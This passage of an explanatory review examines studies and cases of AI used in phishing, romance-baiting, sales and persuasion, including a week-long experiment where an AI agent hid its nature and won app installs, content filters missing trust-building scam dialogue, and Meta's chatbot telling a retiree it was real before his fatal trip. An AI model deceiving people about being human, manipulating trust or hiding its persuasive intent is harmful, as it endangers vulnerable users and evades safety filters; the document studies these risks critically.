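The expert spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The cost depends on where the expert lives. At $34.55 an hour, the average American wage used by Heiding and colleagues, a click costs about $17. At their global average of $2.25, it costs about $1.10, only two to four times as much as a click from the automated emails. Someone with this expertise would usually earn more than the global average, but the comparison helps explain why scam compounds with very cheap labour have been slow to replace it. The main advantage of automation there may be volume, since a model can write to thousands of people a day without more staff to train or supervise.

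Heiding and colleagues also estimate profits, and conclude that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns. They assume that each successful fraud brings in $136 and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to one. The percentages come from legitimate online marketing, because no good figures exist for crime. Using a middle value of 2.35% and the global average wage, they estimate a profit of $98 per hour for the automated system and $1.20 for human experts.

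That comparison is too favourable to automation. It counts half an hour of expert time for every recipient, although the experts wrote one email for their whole group. It also assumes that 54% of strangers would click, as the volunteers did. If the rate were 10%, as in Braunschweig, the automated system's profit would fall to about $14 per hour. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building such a system costs about $16,000, which a criminal would recover after emailing some 9,900 people, or about 70,000 at the Braunschweig rate. On these assumptions, automated spear phishing still looks profitable, but only on a large scale.

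The researchers acknowledge that these estimates also leave out the time needed to turn a click into money. As in Herley's analysis, an attempt may be expensive even if the click that starts it is cheap.

### Older recipients

Most of the people in these experiments were students or employees. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) instead tested model-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California, in collaboration with Reuters. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about email, and each received one to three messages. Twelve (11%) clicked on a link.

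For comparison, Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* mentions that employees fell for 5.8% of the millions of test emails that clients of the security company Proofpoint sent in a year. That figure is a share of emails, while Heiding and Lermen's 11% is a share of people, many of whom received several emails. Per email, Heiding and Lermen had 12 successes out of 268, or about 4.5%, slightly lower than Proofpoint's rate.

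The study shows that ordinary chatbots can write emails that some older people will click on. One of the 12 was an 85-year-old retired doctor who opened an offer of discounts he said he didn't need. The study had no younger group and no emails written by people, so it can't show that older people are easier to deceive or that models make phishing more effective. The reporters had also picked the nine most promising emails from several dozen, as a criminal might.

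### From a click to a loss

None of these experiments tracked what people did after clicking. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* points out that opening a link is often not enough to compromise a computer, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. Usually the victim must also enter a password or make a payment, and even then the fraud can fail. The retired doctor told Reuters that he had once given his card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed a delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

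The Braunschweig figures may be too low because staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when they had no warning. The figures may also be too high because the university let the emails bypass its spam filter, whereas a criminal's emails would have to get through it. The bypass may not have mattered much, since the university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that the team exposed to it. Heiding's emails had to pass the recipients' ordinary filters, and none of the model-written ones was blocked.

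Better filters could change this. Heiding and colleagues asked two language models to rate how suspicious emails were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 of the model-written emails from their experiment, while GPT-4o flagged only 15%. Claude also cleared all 18 legitimate emails, but that is too few to show how many genuine messages it would block in daily use. Even a false alarm rate of one in ten could easily have produced the same result.

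The experiments also tested only single messages. Recipients with doubts could ignore the email or ask a colleague about it, but the systems could not respond to questions or objections. In a scam that depends on trust, the scammer has to handle many of these before mentioning money.

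## An experiment on a week of trust-building chat

Romance-baiting scammers chat with a victim for weeks to build exploitable trust, which is trust cultivated in order to later make a request the victim would refuse from a stranger. The early messages don't have to contain anything harmful, and the person who writes them doesn't have to be the one who asks for money. Junior scam workers already hand the conversation to senior staff when it is time to ask.

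A language model could replace the junior workers if it can build this kind of trust. To test this, Gressel and colleagues had 22 people text two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI agent.

### How the experiment worked

The team recruited 36 volunteers from the lead author's university and related networks. Four took part only in a pilot, and 10 of the 32 in the main study dropped out before the end. The remaining 22 were 14 women and eight men from 12 countries, most with a university degree. The team told participants the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. The rules allowed only text, so nobody could ask for a photo or a call.

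One partner was a person from the same university, whom the team had trained in scammers' tactics for six hours over two days. The other was the agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write messages and GPT-4o to summarise earlier conversations. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks and victims' chats, but each had their own life story and topics. Both posed as someone of the opposite gender to the participant, and the conversations stayed platonic.

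The agent's plan moved from light topics to more personal ones. The first days covered food, hobbies and childhood memories. On the fourth day the agent's character was ill, which invited sympathy. On the fifth day the character mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh day it asked the participant to install and review the app. The human partners ended the week by recommending a puzzle app. Both apps were harmless.

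### How much participants trusted each partner

After the week, participants rated statements about each partner from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The agent averaged 3.78 and the human partners averaged 3.31, according to Andy Greenberg's WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026). The agent scored higher on every scale. The table gives the p-value for each scale, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if people trusted both partners equally.

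| Scale | What a typical statement was about | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Being able to confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling less lonely after talking to the partner | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Counting on the partner to keep promises | 0.076 |
| Trust online | Being comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Average of the scales above | 0.007 |

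When researchers make several comparisons, at least one is more likely to look significant by chance. The results for emotional trust and overall trust remain significant after a standard correction for five comparisons, but the result for connection does not.

The agent therefore had its clearest lead in participants' willingness to confide in it. The difference in reliableness, which seems closer to what people need to feel before they hand over money, could be due to chance. But with only 22 people, the experiment can't show that the agent was better at seeming caring than at seeming dependable. The online scale was also imprecise, because one of its three statements was about whether participants expressed their real opinions on WhatsApp and didn't mention the partner.

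### Why participants preferred the agent

Participants described the agent as positive, attentive and interested in everything they told it. One called it a very good listener, and another said talking to it was "almost addictive". Gressel and colleagues report that participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, two to four times as many as they sent to the human partner.

The message counts are hard to interpret because the agent itself encouraged replies. It split its texts into short bursts and wrote again after long silences, while the human partners were texting as part of their jobs. People may have written more because they liked the agent, or come to like it because it kept writing to them. Persistence may therefore explain part of why people seemed to like the agent. This isn't a flaw in the experiment, since a real scam could use the same advantage.

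No one appears to have repeated the week-long experiment. The nearest independent evidence comes from *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), which studied 492 students for about 15 minutes each. Participants answered a series of questions and, after each one, read a partner's answer to it. All the partners' answers had been written beforehand, some by students and the others by Google's PaLM 2 in the voice of invented students.

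When participants believed the partner was human and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students (4.48 versus 3.85 on a nine-point scale). With small talk, they felt closer to the students, though that difference could be due to chance. Telling participants that the partner was an AI lowered closeness, whether an AI or a student had written the answers.

The AI's answers in this study were fixed in advance, so its advantage could not have come from listening well. Kleinert and colleagues found that its answers contained more about feelings, relationships and the self, and that participants felt closer to partners who revealed more. Gressel's agent also had instructions to reveal personal things gradually, so its success may have come partly from what it told people about its invented life, as well as from the attention it paid to theirs.

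### What happened when someone became suspicious

Some participants briefly doubted that the agent was human, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to write its replies, and it said it was typing between work projects. She believed it, and later wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

The agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, but participants accepted its excuse that it was feeling forgetful that day. According to Greenberg, only one of the 22 worked out without help that they were talking to an AI.

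Yet when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. That can explain why people felt they should have known, but not why so many were right, because only about 11 would have guessed correctly if the chats had contained no clues.

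Participants had evidently noticed differences without treating them as signs of a machine. The reveal may also have helped them identify the AI, since Gressel and colleagues' message said it was "designed to build trust", which pointed to the friendlier partner. They also had a human partner for comparison. Still, the result suggests that the agent went undetected largely because nobody was looking for a machine. Many more participants might have detected it if they had been warned at the start.

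### The request to install an app

The agent persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18% to install theirs. In a group of 22, that is about ten people compared with four. The agent's true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 65%, and the human partners' from 7% to 39%.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but do not report a test. Because everyone received both requests, a test should look at the people who agreed to only one of them. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's, then six people agreed only to the agent's request and nobody agreed only to the human's. Chance alone would produce a split this one-sided about 3% of the time. If one of the four turned the agent down, the split becomes seven to one and the probability rises to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The difference is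 therefore significant only if all four installed both apps.

The two requests also differed. The agent's character asked for help with an app he or she had worked on, while the human partner suggested a game. Someone might well install an app as a favour to a friend but have no interest in a game. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made participants suspicious. They could have avoided that and kept the comparison fair by swapping the apps for half of the participants. Because they didn't, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the partner and how much from the app.

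The choice of human partners probably favoured the agent too. Greenberg's article describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but the team reports using university recruits with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat. Such scammers might have matched or beaten the agent. The experiment shows that a model can do better than briefly trained amateurs, but a criminal would care more about how it compares with experienced scammers.

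Other weaknesses raised the figures for both partners, so they do not explain the agent's lead but do make 46% a poor forecast for real targets:

- The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, according to an earlier version of the paper by Gressel and colleagues. Installing an app that a university researcher recommends is fairly reasonable.
- Participants received a small payment for chatting every day, whereas the target of a scam can simply stop replying. The experiment therefore says little about the first few messages, when scammers lose many of their targets.
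- Ten people dropped out, some because they lost interest. If all ten would have refused both requests, the rates fall to about 31% and 13%.

Two things may have held the agent back. Its models were already old when the results appeared, and newer ones might write more convincingly. Gressel and colleagues also argue that educated people who are used to technology should be harder to fool than typical victims. That is plausible for spotting a machine, but people in a university study have less reason to fear fraud than people who hear from a stranger.

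The ban on romance could have raised or lowered the agent's chance of getting a favour. Attraction might make someone more willing to do one, but it would also lead to requests for photos and video calls, which this agent could not have met.

### From an app to a payment

Installing an app is a step in many of these frauds, including the one that Chatterbox recorded. But a victim of romance-baiting then has to deposit money, usually more than once, which is a bigger commitment than installing a free app from an official store. Gressel and colleagues say that their rates do not predict financial losses.

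Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure trust using a game in which participants could transfer real money to their partner. Nearly half transferred the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the partners, so the team dropped the analysis.

In a later experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with a person. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed their decisions. This is only indirect evidence about fraud, because participants knew which adviser was an AI and had not spent a week befriending it.

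The experiment also didn't test a handover from the agent to a person. The agent made its own request, whereas a scam operation would probably have a person take over before any mention of investing. The victim would then have to keep trusting the account after the writer changed. Victims already do this in scams run entirely by people, but a senior scammer might find it harder to imitate a tireless, attentive model than to imitate a junior colleague.

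### What content filters look for

An early handover would also keep anything that looks like fraud out of the model's part of the conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested whether three content filters, programs that developers can use to check messages for harmful material, would flag that part anyway. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of contact and trust-building but no request for money. For comparison, it also wrote 250 tax scams, 250 online-selling scams and 250 ordinary chats. The table shows the share of dialogues in which a filter flagged at least one message.

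| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective API (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-selling scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues judged every flag in the romance-baiting dialogues to be a false alarm, so they report that the filters detected none of the romance-baiting. One filter, for example, classified a message about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the romance-baiting dialogues and only one ordinary chat, so its mistakes were not entirely random. But each romance-baiting dialogue contained at least 210 messages, which gave the filter many chances to make a mistake. People also would not learn from a harassment warning that they were being groomed for fraud.

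Only Llama Guard's result is strong evidence about romance-baiting in particular. The other two filters mainly look for abusive or otherwise harmful language, and they missed every tax scam as well. Llama Guard caught nearly all of the tax scams because they contained threats and urgent demands, so it can detect fraud when the wording reveals it. In the romance-baiting dialogues, someone asks whether the other person has eaten lunch. A filter that judges each message by its content has no basis for flagging this, since a real friend could kindly ask the same thing. The question is part of a fraud because of the sender's plan, which does not appear in the message.

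The models themselves are also a safeguard, and they may have improved. Anthropic told Greenberg that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this test probably included the request for money, which is much easier to recognise than the friendship-building before it. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, also found that the safeguards of leading models held up in simulated romance scams, but that scammers could misuse medium-sized open-weight models.

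Gressel and colleagues propose that filters follow the course of a conversation instead of judging single messages, and flag sequences such as unusually fast-growing intimacy followed by a turn towards investment. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a similar system. It uses GPT-4o and a user's message history to assign messages from the app Line to the stages of a romance scam, from the first attractive profile through grooming to the request for money.

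Such a filter needs access to the whole conversation, which few parties have. The provider of a hosted model sees only the part that its model writes. Scammers also move their targets from dating sites to encrypted messengers, partly to escape the sites' checks. The victim's phone may be the only place with a complete record, so a filter installed there, if the victim agreed to it, could check more of the conversation than one anywhere else.

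A scam filter would also have to avoid alarming people whose new friends are genuine. Suppose one in 1,000 new online friendships is a scam, and a filter catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of real friendships. It would raise about 11 false alarms for every scam it caught. Waiting until someone mentions an investment would reduce the false alarms, but by then the victim may trust the scammer more than the warning.

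## Experiments and cases in selling and persuasion

A business that automates its sales conversations saves on wages but may lose customers who don't want to talk to a machine, so it has a motive to let them believe a person is writing. The strength of that motive depends on how much less people buy when they know the seller is software. Political campaigners and advertisers face the related question of whether an argument loses its force when readers know software wrote it.

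### A sales call with and without disclosure

In the best-known experiment on AI selling, which predates ChatGPT, Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker (*Machines vs. Humans*, 2019). Customers who did not know that the caller was a bot bought as often as those who spoke to proficient staff, and four times as often as those who spoke to inexperienced staff. When the bot disclosed what it was before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%, which put its sales slightly below those of inexperienced staff.

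The drop in sales came from what customers believed, since the bot was equally competent whether or not it was disclosed. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Their calls were also shorter, but Luo and colleagues found that hang-ups did not explain the lost sales. The loss was smaller when disclosure came later and among customers who had used AI before. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the journal's publisher, also names customer pushback as the main cause.

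These were tightly scripted voice calls, made by a system far simpler than a language model. A script leaves few chances to say something odd, which may have helped the undisclosed bot pass as human. Attitudes may also have changed, since experience with AI softened the effect in 2019 and many more people now have that experience.

### Sales experiments with current systems

A more recent trial suggests that a chatbot can now sell as well as staff even when it discloses that it is an AI. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested a sales agent called Javo on 100 shopping, travel and service websites. On 20 of them, Javo competed with the sites' own chat staff, 59 people in all, and told visitors in its greeting that it was an AI. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with an employee. A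 conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with an employee.

The trial had no undisclosed version of Javo, so it cannot show how much disclosure reduced sales. It also counted only visitors who chose to chat, and people who dislike talking to machines may never have opened the chat window.

The figures warrant caution because Benjamin Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the paper reports no independent review of its statistics. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. In another comparison, Javo and a general-purpose model ran behind identical chat windows, which about 8% of visitors used. Those visitors were 21.6% more likely to buy when the chat ran on Javo, yet revenue per visitor, counting everyone who came to the sites, was 16.9% higher with Javo. Visitors who never opened the chat had no reason to spend differently, so the 8% who used it must have accounted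 for most of the sites' revenue or placed much larger orders with Javo. Tannenbaum had predicted a difference of only 1% to 4%.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity (2025)* describes larger field experiments at an online retailer. According to Tannenbaum, a chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales there by 16.3%. The chatbot was compared with no such service, so the result is little evidence of whether customers would have preferred a person.

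One large experiment did vary the label at random, though on written summaries instead of a conversation. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with an Asian car-sales platform and 152,634 of its users. Product pages showed a summary of customer reviews that was either balanced or entirely positive, and the platform credited it to an AI, to a human editor or to nobody. The table shows how many cars each group of roughly 22,000 people bought.

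| Label on the summary | Balanced summary | Positive-only summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 85 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 97 | 110 |
| "AI-Generated" | 38 | 87 |

When a review summary covered both strengths and weaknesses, the AI label nearly halved purchases compared with no label. It also raised dealer consultations from 1,752 to 2,164, so it did not put people off the cars at first. Choi and colleagues suggest that readers assumed an AI had worked through all the reviews and therefore took the weaknesses it listed more seriously. The label made almost no difference to purchases when the summary was entirely positive, which supports this explanation over a general distrust of AI.

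In the table, the human editor label had the most purchases with both kinds of summary. The numbers are small, and the advantage over no label could be due to chance, but the result would still give a seller a reason to put a person's name on text that a machine wrote.

### Whether an argument needs a human author

Most experiments on opinions have found that a model can persuade people who know, or correctly suspect, that it is an AI. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each debated a social or political question with GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

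About three-quarters of GPT-4's debate opponents recognised it as an AI, so it did not win by passing as human. People who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards its position than those who thought they were debating a human. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have taken a well-made argument as a sign that their opponent was one.

The experiment became known as evidence that personal data makes persuasion more effective, but that evidence is now weaker. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

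A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), also found little benefit from personal data. It had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Supplying facts and evidence was the best strategy and moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning technique based on listening and personal exchange, did worse than the plain instruction. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

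*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about policies that carried an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages moved participants' opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw one believed it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a model weakened conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human.

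Studies differ on whether people are less persuaded when they know they are dealing with AI. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports that a chatbot reduced belief in medical conspiracy theories, and concludes that it worked despite people's awareness that it was artificial. *Persuasion with Large Language Models (2024)*, a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to AI instead of a human. Such judgements are weaker evidence than a change of mind. In another experiment from the survey, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to follow its advice.

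### The cost of writing like a person

Passing as human may make a model less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader, without telling participants which they were talking to. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, debaters who had practised against the AI by 9.7, and the models by about 14.

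The models wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers then limited the models to the debaters' length and speed. Participants found the limited models more human-like, but their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The models' factual claims had fallen from about 37 to 12 per conversation, which probably explains most of the loss.

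Impersonators in live chat have to work under similar limits, as the agent in Gressel's WhatsApp experiment did. On this evidence, such a system should persuade about as well as a very good human debater, which would still be valuable to someone running thousands of conversations at once.

In the same study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with a model or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. These sums are small, and neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later.

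### Why a label might cut sales but not persuasion

A likely explanation is that a label has more effect on whether people engage than on whether an argument convinces them. The customers in Luo's study received a sales call and could be curt or hang up. People in persuasion experiments have agreed to take part and usually have to read the message or hold a conversation to finish the study, so a label has little chance to drive them away.

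In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive bot about a policy for at least two rounds. The bot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. They acknowledge that people outside a study could ignore a persuasive message or leave the chat sooner. The label also gave participants little new information, since 98% to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

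Tannenbaum's trial fits this explanation, because the visitors it counted had already chosen to chat. Choi's car shoppers fit less well, since the AI label increased their early interest but reduced their purchases. The studies also differ in medium, date and what they asked of people, which ranged from moving a slider on a survey to committing to a loan or a car. The explanation will remain uncertain until someone randomly varies whether a modern sales agent discloses that it is an AI when it writes to people uninvited.

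If this is right, people who contact strangers have the most to gain from hiding their use of AI. A romance scammer or a cold-calling salesperson needs a reply before trying to persuade anyone, whereas a shop can leave its chatbot for customers who are willing to use it.

### Hiding the purpose instead of the machine

A chatbot that doesn't pose as a person can still mislead people about its purpose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick one of these about 20% of the time.

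| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Same, with an instruction to hide its intent | 40.7% |

Persuasion in conversation worked far better than prominent placement on the page, and labels did not significantly reduce its effect. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without a label, only 22% reported noticing any bias. That fell to 15% when the chatbot also hid its intent, although hiding it made the chatbot less effective. The stakes were low, and most participants in every group took $1 instead of the book when the researchers offered it.

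Fuller disclosure had a larger effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where a third group saw the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. This cut the average change of opinion to 6.3 points, about half the change with the AI label alone. Participants also became more critical of the campaign behind the bot and favoured stronger penalties for it. A bot's full instructions give people much more information than the word "Sponsored", but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why that label did so little.

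### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The participants in all these persuasion experiments knew they were in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test people who did not know, and chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their minds.

The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. A second program searched each user's history to tailor the reply to that person. Many comments relied on invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the characters.

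The team then told the forum's moderators and sent them a draft of the results. According to the draft, personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users' comments. Comments from a model trained on the forum's own successful comments earned one 9% of the time. No user, according to the draft, had raised the concern that the accounts might be AI.

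The draft's comparison with ordinary users is weak. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different versions of the AI, but human commenters chose which posts to answer. Many human comments on the forum are jokes, questions or brief asides that nobody expects to change a mind, whereas every AI comment was an attempt to win a delta. A fair test would have compared the AI with people who were trying equally hard to persuade, on randomly chosen posts.

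The invented identities are a further problem, because an honest user cannot claim to be a trauma counsellor whenever it would help. Some of the AI's success may have come from lying about experience instead of arguing well, and the draft's figures do not separate the two. Personal data added only a percentage point, which is consistent with other studies.

Moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers had apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but called the study "crucial" because of the topic's importance to society. The moderators replied that it was neither necessary nor new. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on people who had not consented, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit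 users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

That example answers only part of the researchers' case. Tests on old posts can show whether a model writes convincing replies, but not whether a live forum would notice it posing as a member. The researchers' argument is weak for a different reason, because the importance of a question does not give anyone permission to use other people to answer it. Someone who posted about a painful subject may have confided in a model pretending to be a survivor. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had joined the forum to escape the hostility of other social media, told The Washington Post (2025) that the experiment left him feeling violated.

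The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it had warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It later promised an investigation and said the researchers had decided not to publish. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company prepared legal demands, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. Three other researchers, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there was "no question" the experiment was unethical, but they defended public-interest experiments done openly.

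### Where automated marketing becomes deception

Most automated marketing deceives nobody. People who receive a newsletter that greets them by their first name know that a company sent it to thousands of others, and people who use a chat window headed "AI assistant" can see that an AI is answering. Marketing becomes deceptive when a business creates, or knowingly exploits, a false belief that is likely to affect people's decisions. The belief may be about who is writing, whether the writer has used the product, how many people share an opinion, or who is paying for a recommendation.

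The book-selling chatbot did not need to pose as a person to mislead people about why it recommended certain titles, so impersonation is only one of several kinds of deception. A shop's chatbot that has a human name and doesn't disclose that it is an AI is harder to judge. The omission does little harm if customers would behave the same way knowing it was a chatbot, but Luo's result suggests that at least some would not.

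Paid chat on subscription platforms such as OnlyFans is a clearer case, because fans are paying to exchange private messages with a particular creator. Agencies have long hired workers, known as chatters, to answer in the creator's name. WIRED reported in December 2024 that some creators and agencies had begun to use AI software for this work. Companies sell such software openly, but it is unclear how many paid conversations it handles and how many of the fans know. Subscribers who sued OnlyFans's owner and several agencies in 2024 alleged that they had been deceived, but their complaint was about human chatters.

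Some services plant product mentions in other people's conversations. In 2024, 404 Media described one called ReplyGuy, which advertised that it would find relevant discussions on social media and post replies recommending a client's product. Such a reply is astroturfing if it reads as the opinion of an independent user. The advertisement does not show how many replies readers took for genuine or whether the replies led to sales.

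The best-documented case of machine-written reviews involves Rytr, a writing tool with a feature for producing customer reviews and testimonials. In a 2024 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the tool invented specific details that its users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the feature. The complaint did not show that any of these reviews had deceived a customer, and two of the five commissioners dissented. In December 2025 the Commission, under new leadership, set the order aside. Federal rules still prohibit fake reviews, including those written by AI.

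### A Meta chatbot that claimed to be real

In the most serious of these cases, the company had labelled its chatbot as an AI. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes what happened to Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. He had suffered a stroke years earlier and had recently become confused and got lost near his home. He began chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a character created by Facebook's owner, Meta.

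A notice at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name. A blue tick, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture.

The chatbot became romantic and proposed a meeting. Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and later gave him an address in New York and a door code. In March 2025, he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

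The chatbot's statements are well established because his family gave Reuters the transcript. Meta confirmed that an internal policy document Reuters had obtained was genuine. According to Horwitz, the document, which was more than 200 pages long, placed no restriction on bots telling users they were real people. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it allowed such claims. Current and former employees attributed the company's policies to its wish to keep people chatting.

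It is harder to establish whether the lie caused the journey. Wongbandue's daughter Julie believes that he would probably not have gone if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. The transcript partly supports her view, since he kept asking whether it was real and accepted the invitation only after it had reassured him. But he also set off after his wife and daughter had tried to talk him out of the trip. His son called the police, who said they could not stop him and only persuaded him to carry a tracking device. Because of his confusion, the case is also weak evidence of how an average user would react to the same messages.

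Wongbandue's case shows why a label may work better in an experiment than in a product. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept a banner visible throughout the chat, and nearly everyone remembered it. Wongbandue's notice disappeared after a few messages, and when he asked the chatbot directly, it contradicted the label. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found the chatbot, Billie, still suggesting dates, this time at a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan.

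## What is known about use in real fraud

Most of what is known about how criminals use language models comes from people who worked in scam operations, companies that banned scammers' accounts, and victims who reported losses. Every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI in late 2024 and 2025 described daily use of ChatGPT. But in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, only about one complaint in 45 mentions AI.

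### What insiders described

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal companies house large workforces, often under coercion. Of these, 115 had done low-level scam work, and most of that group had survived human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The team found them through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the region. To protect them, the interviewers took notes but made no recordings.

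The evidence on AI comes from the 34 interviews held after the team added questions about it in late 2024. All 34 insiders reported daily use of ChatGPT, and 30 mentioned instructions to reach it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Workers also had strict orders to avoid Chinese models, because their bosses feared government surveillance.

Most of this use was copying and pasting. A worker would paste in a rough draft or a clumsy translation and ask for the same message in a particular voice, such as that of an upper-class professional. Workers also used ChatGPT to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, or pasted in a victim's latest messages and asked for a reply. More automated methods were still uncommon, and fewer than 35% of the insiders described them. Some operations used a model to vary the "wrong number" texts that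 open many scams, and some were testing whether one worker could use a model to answer several victims at once.

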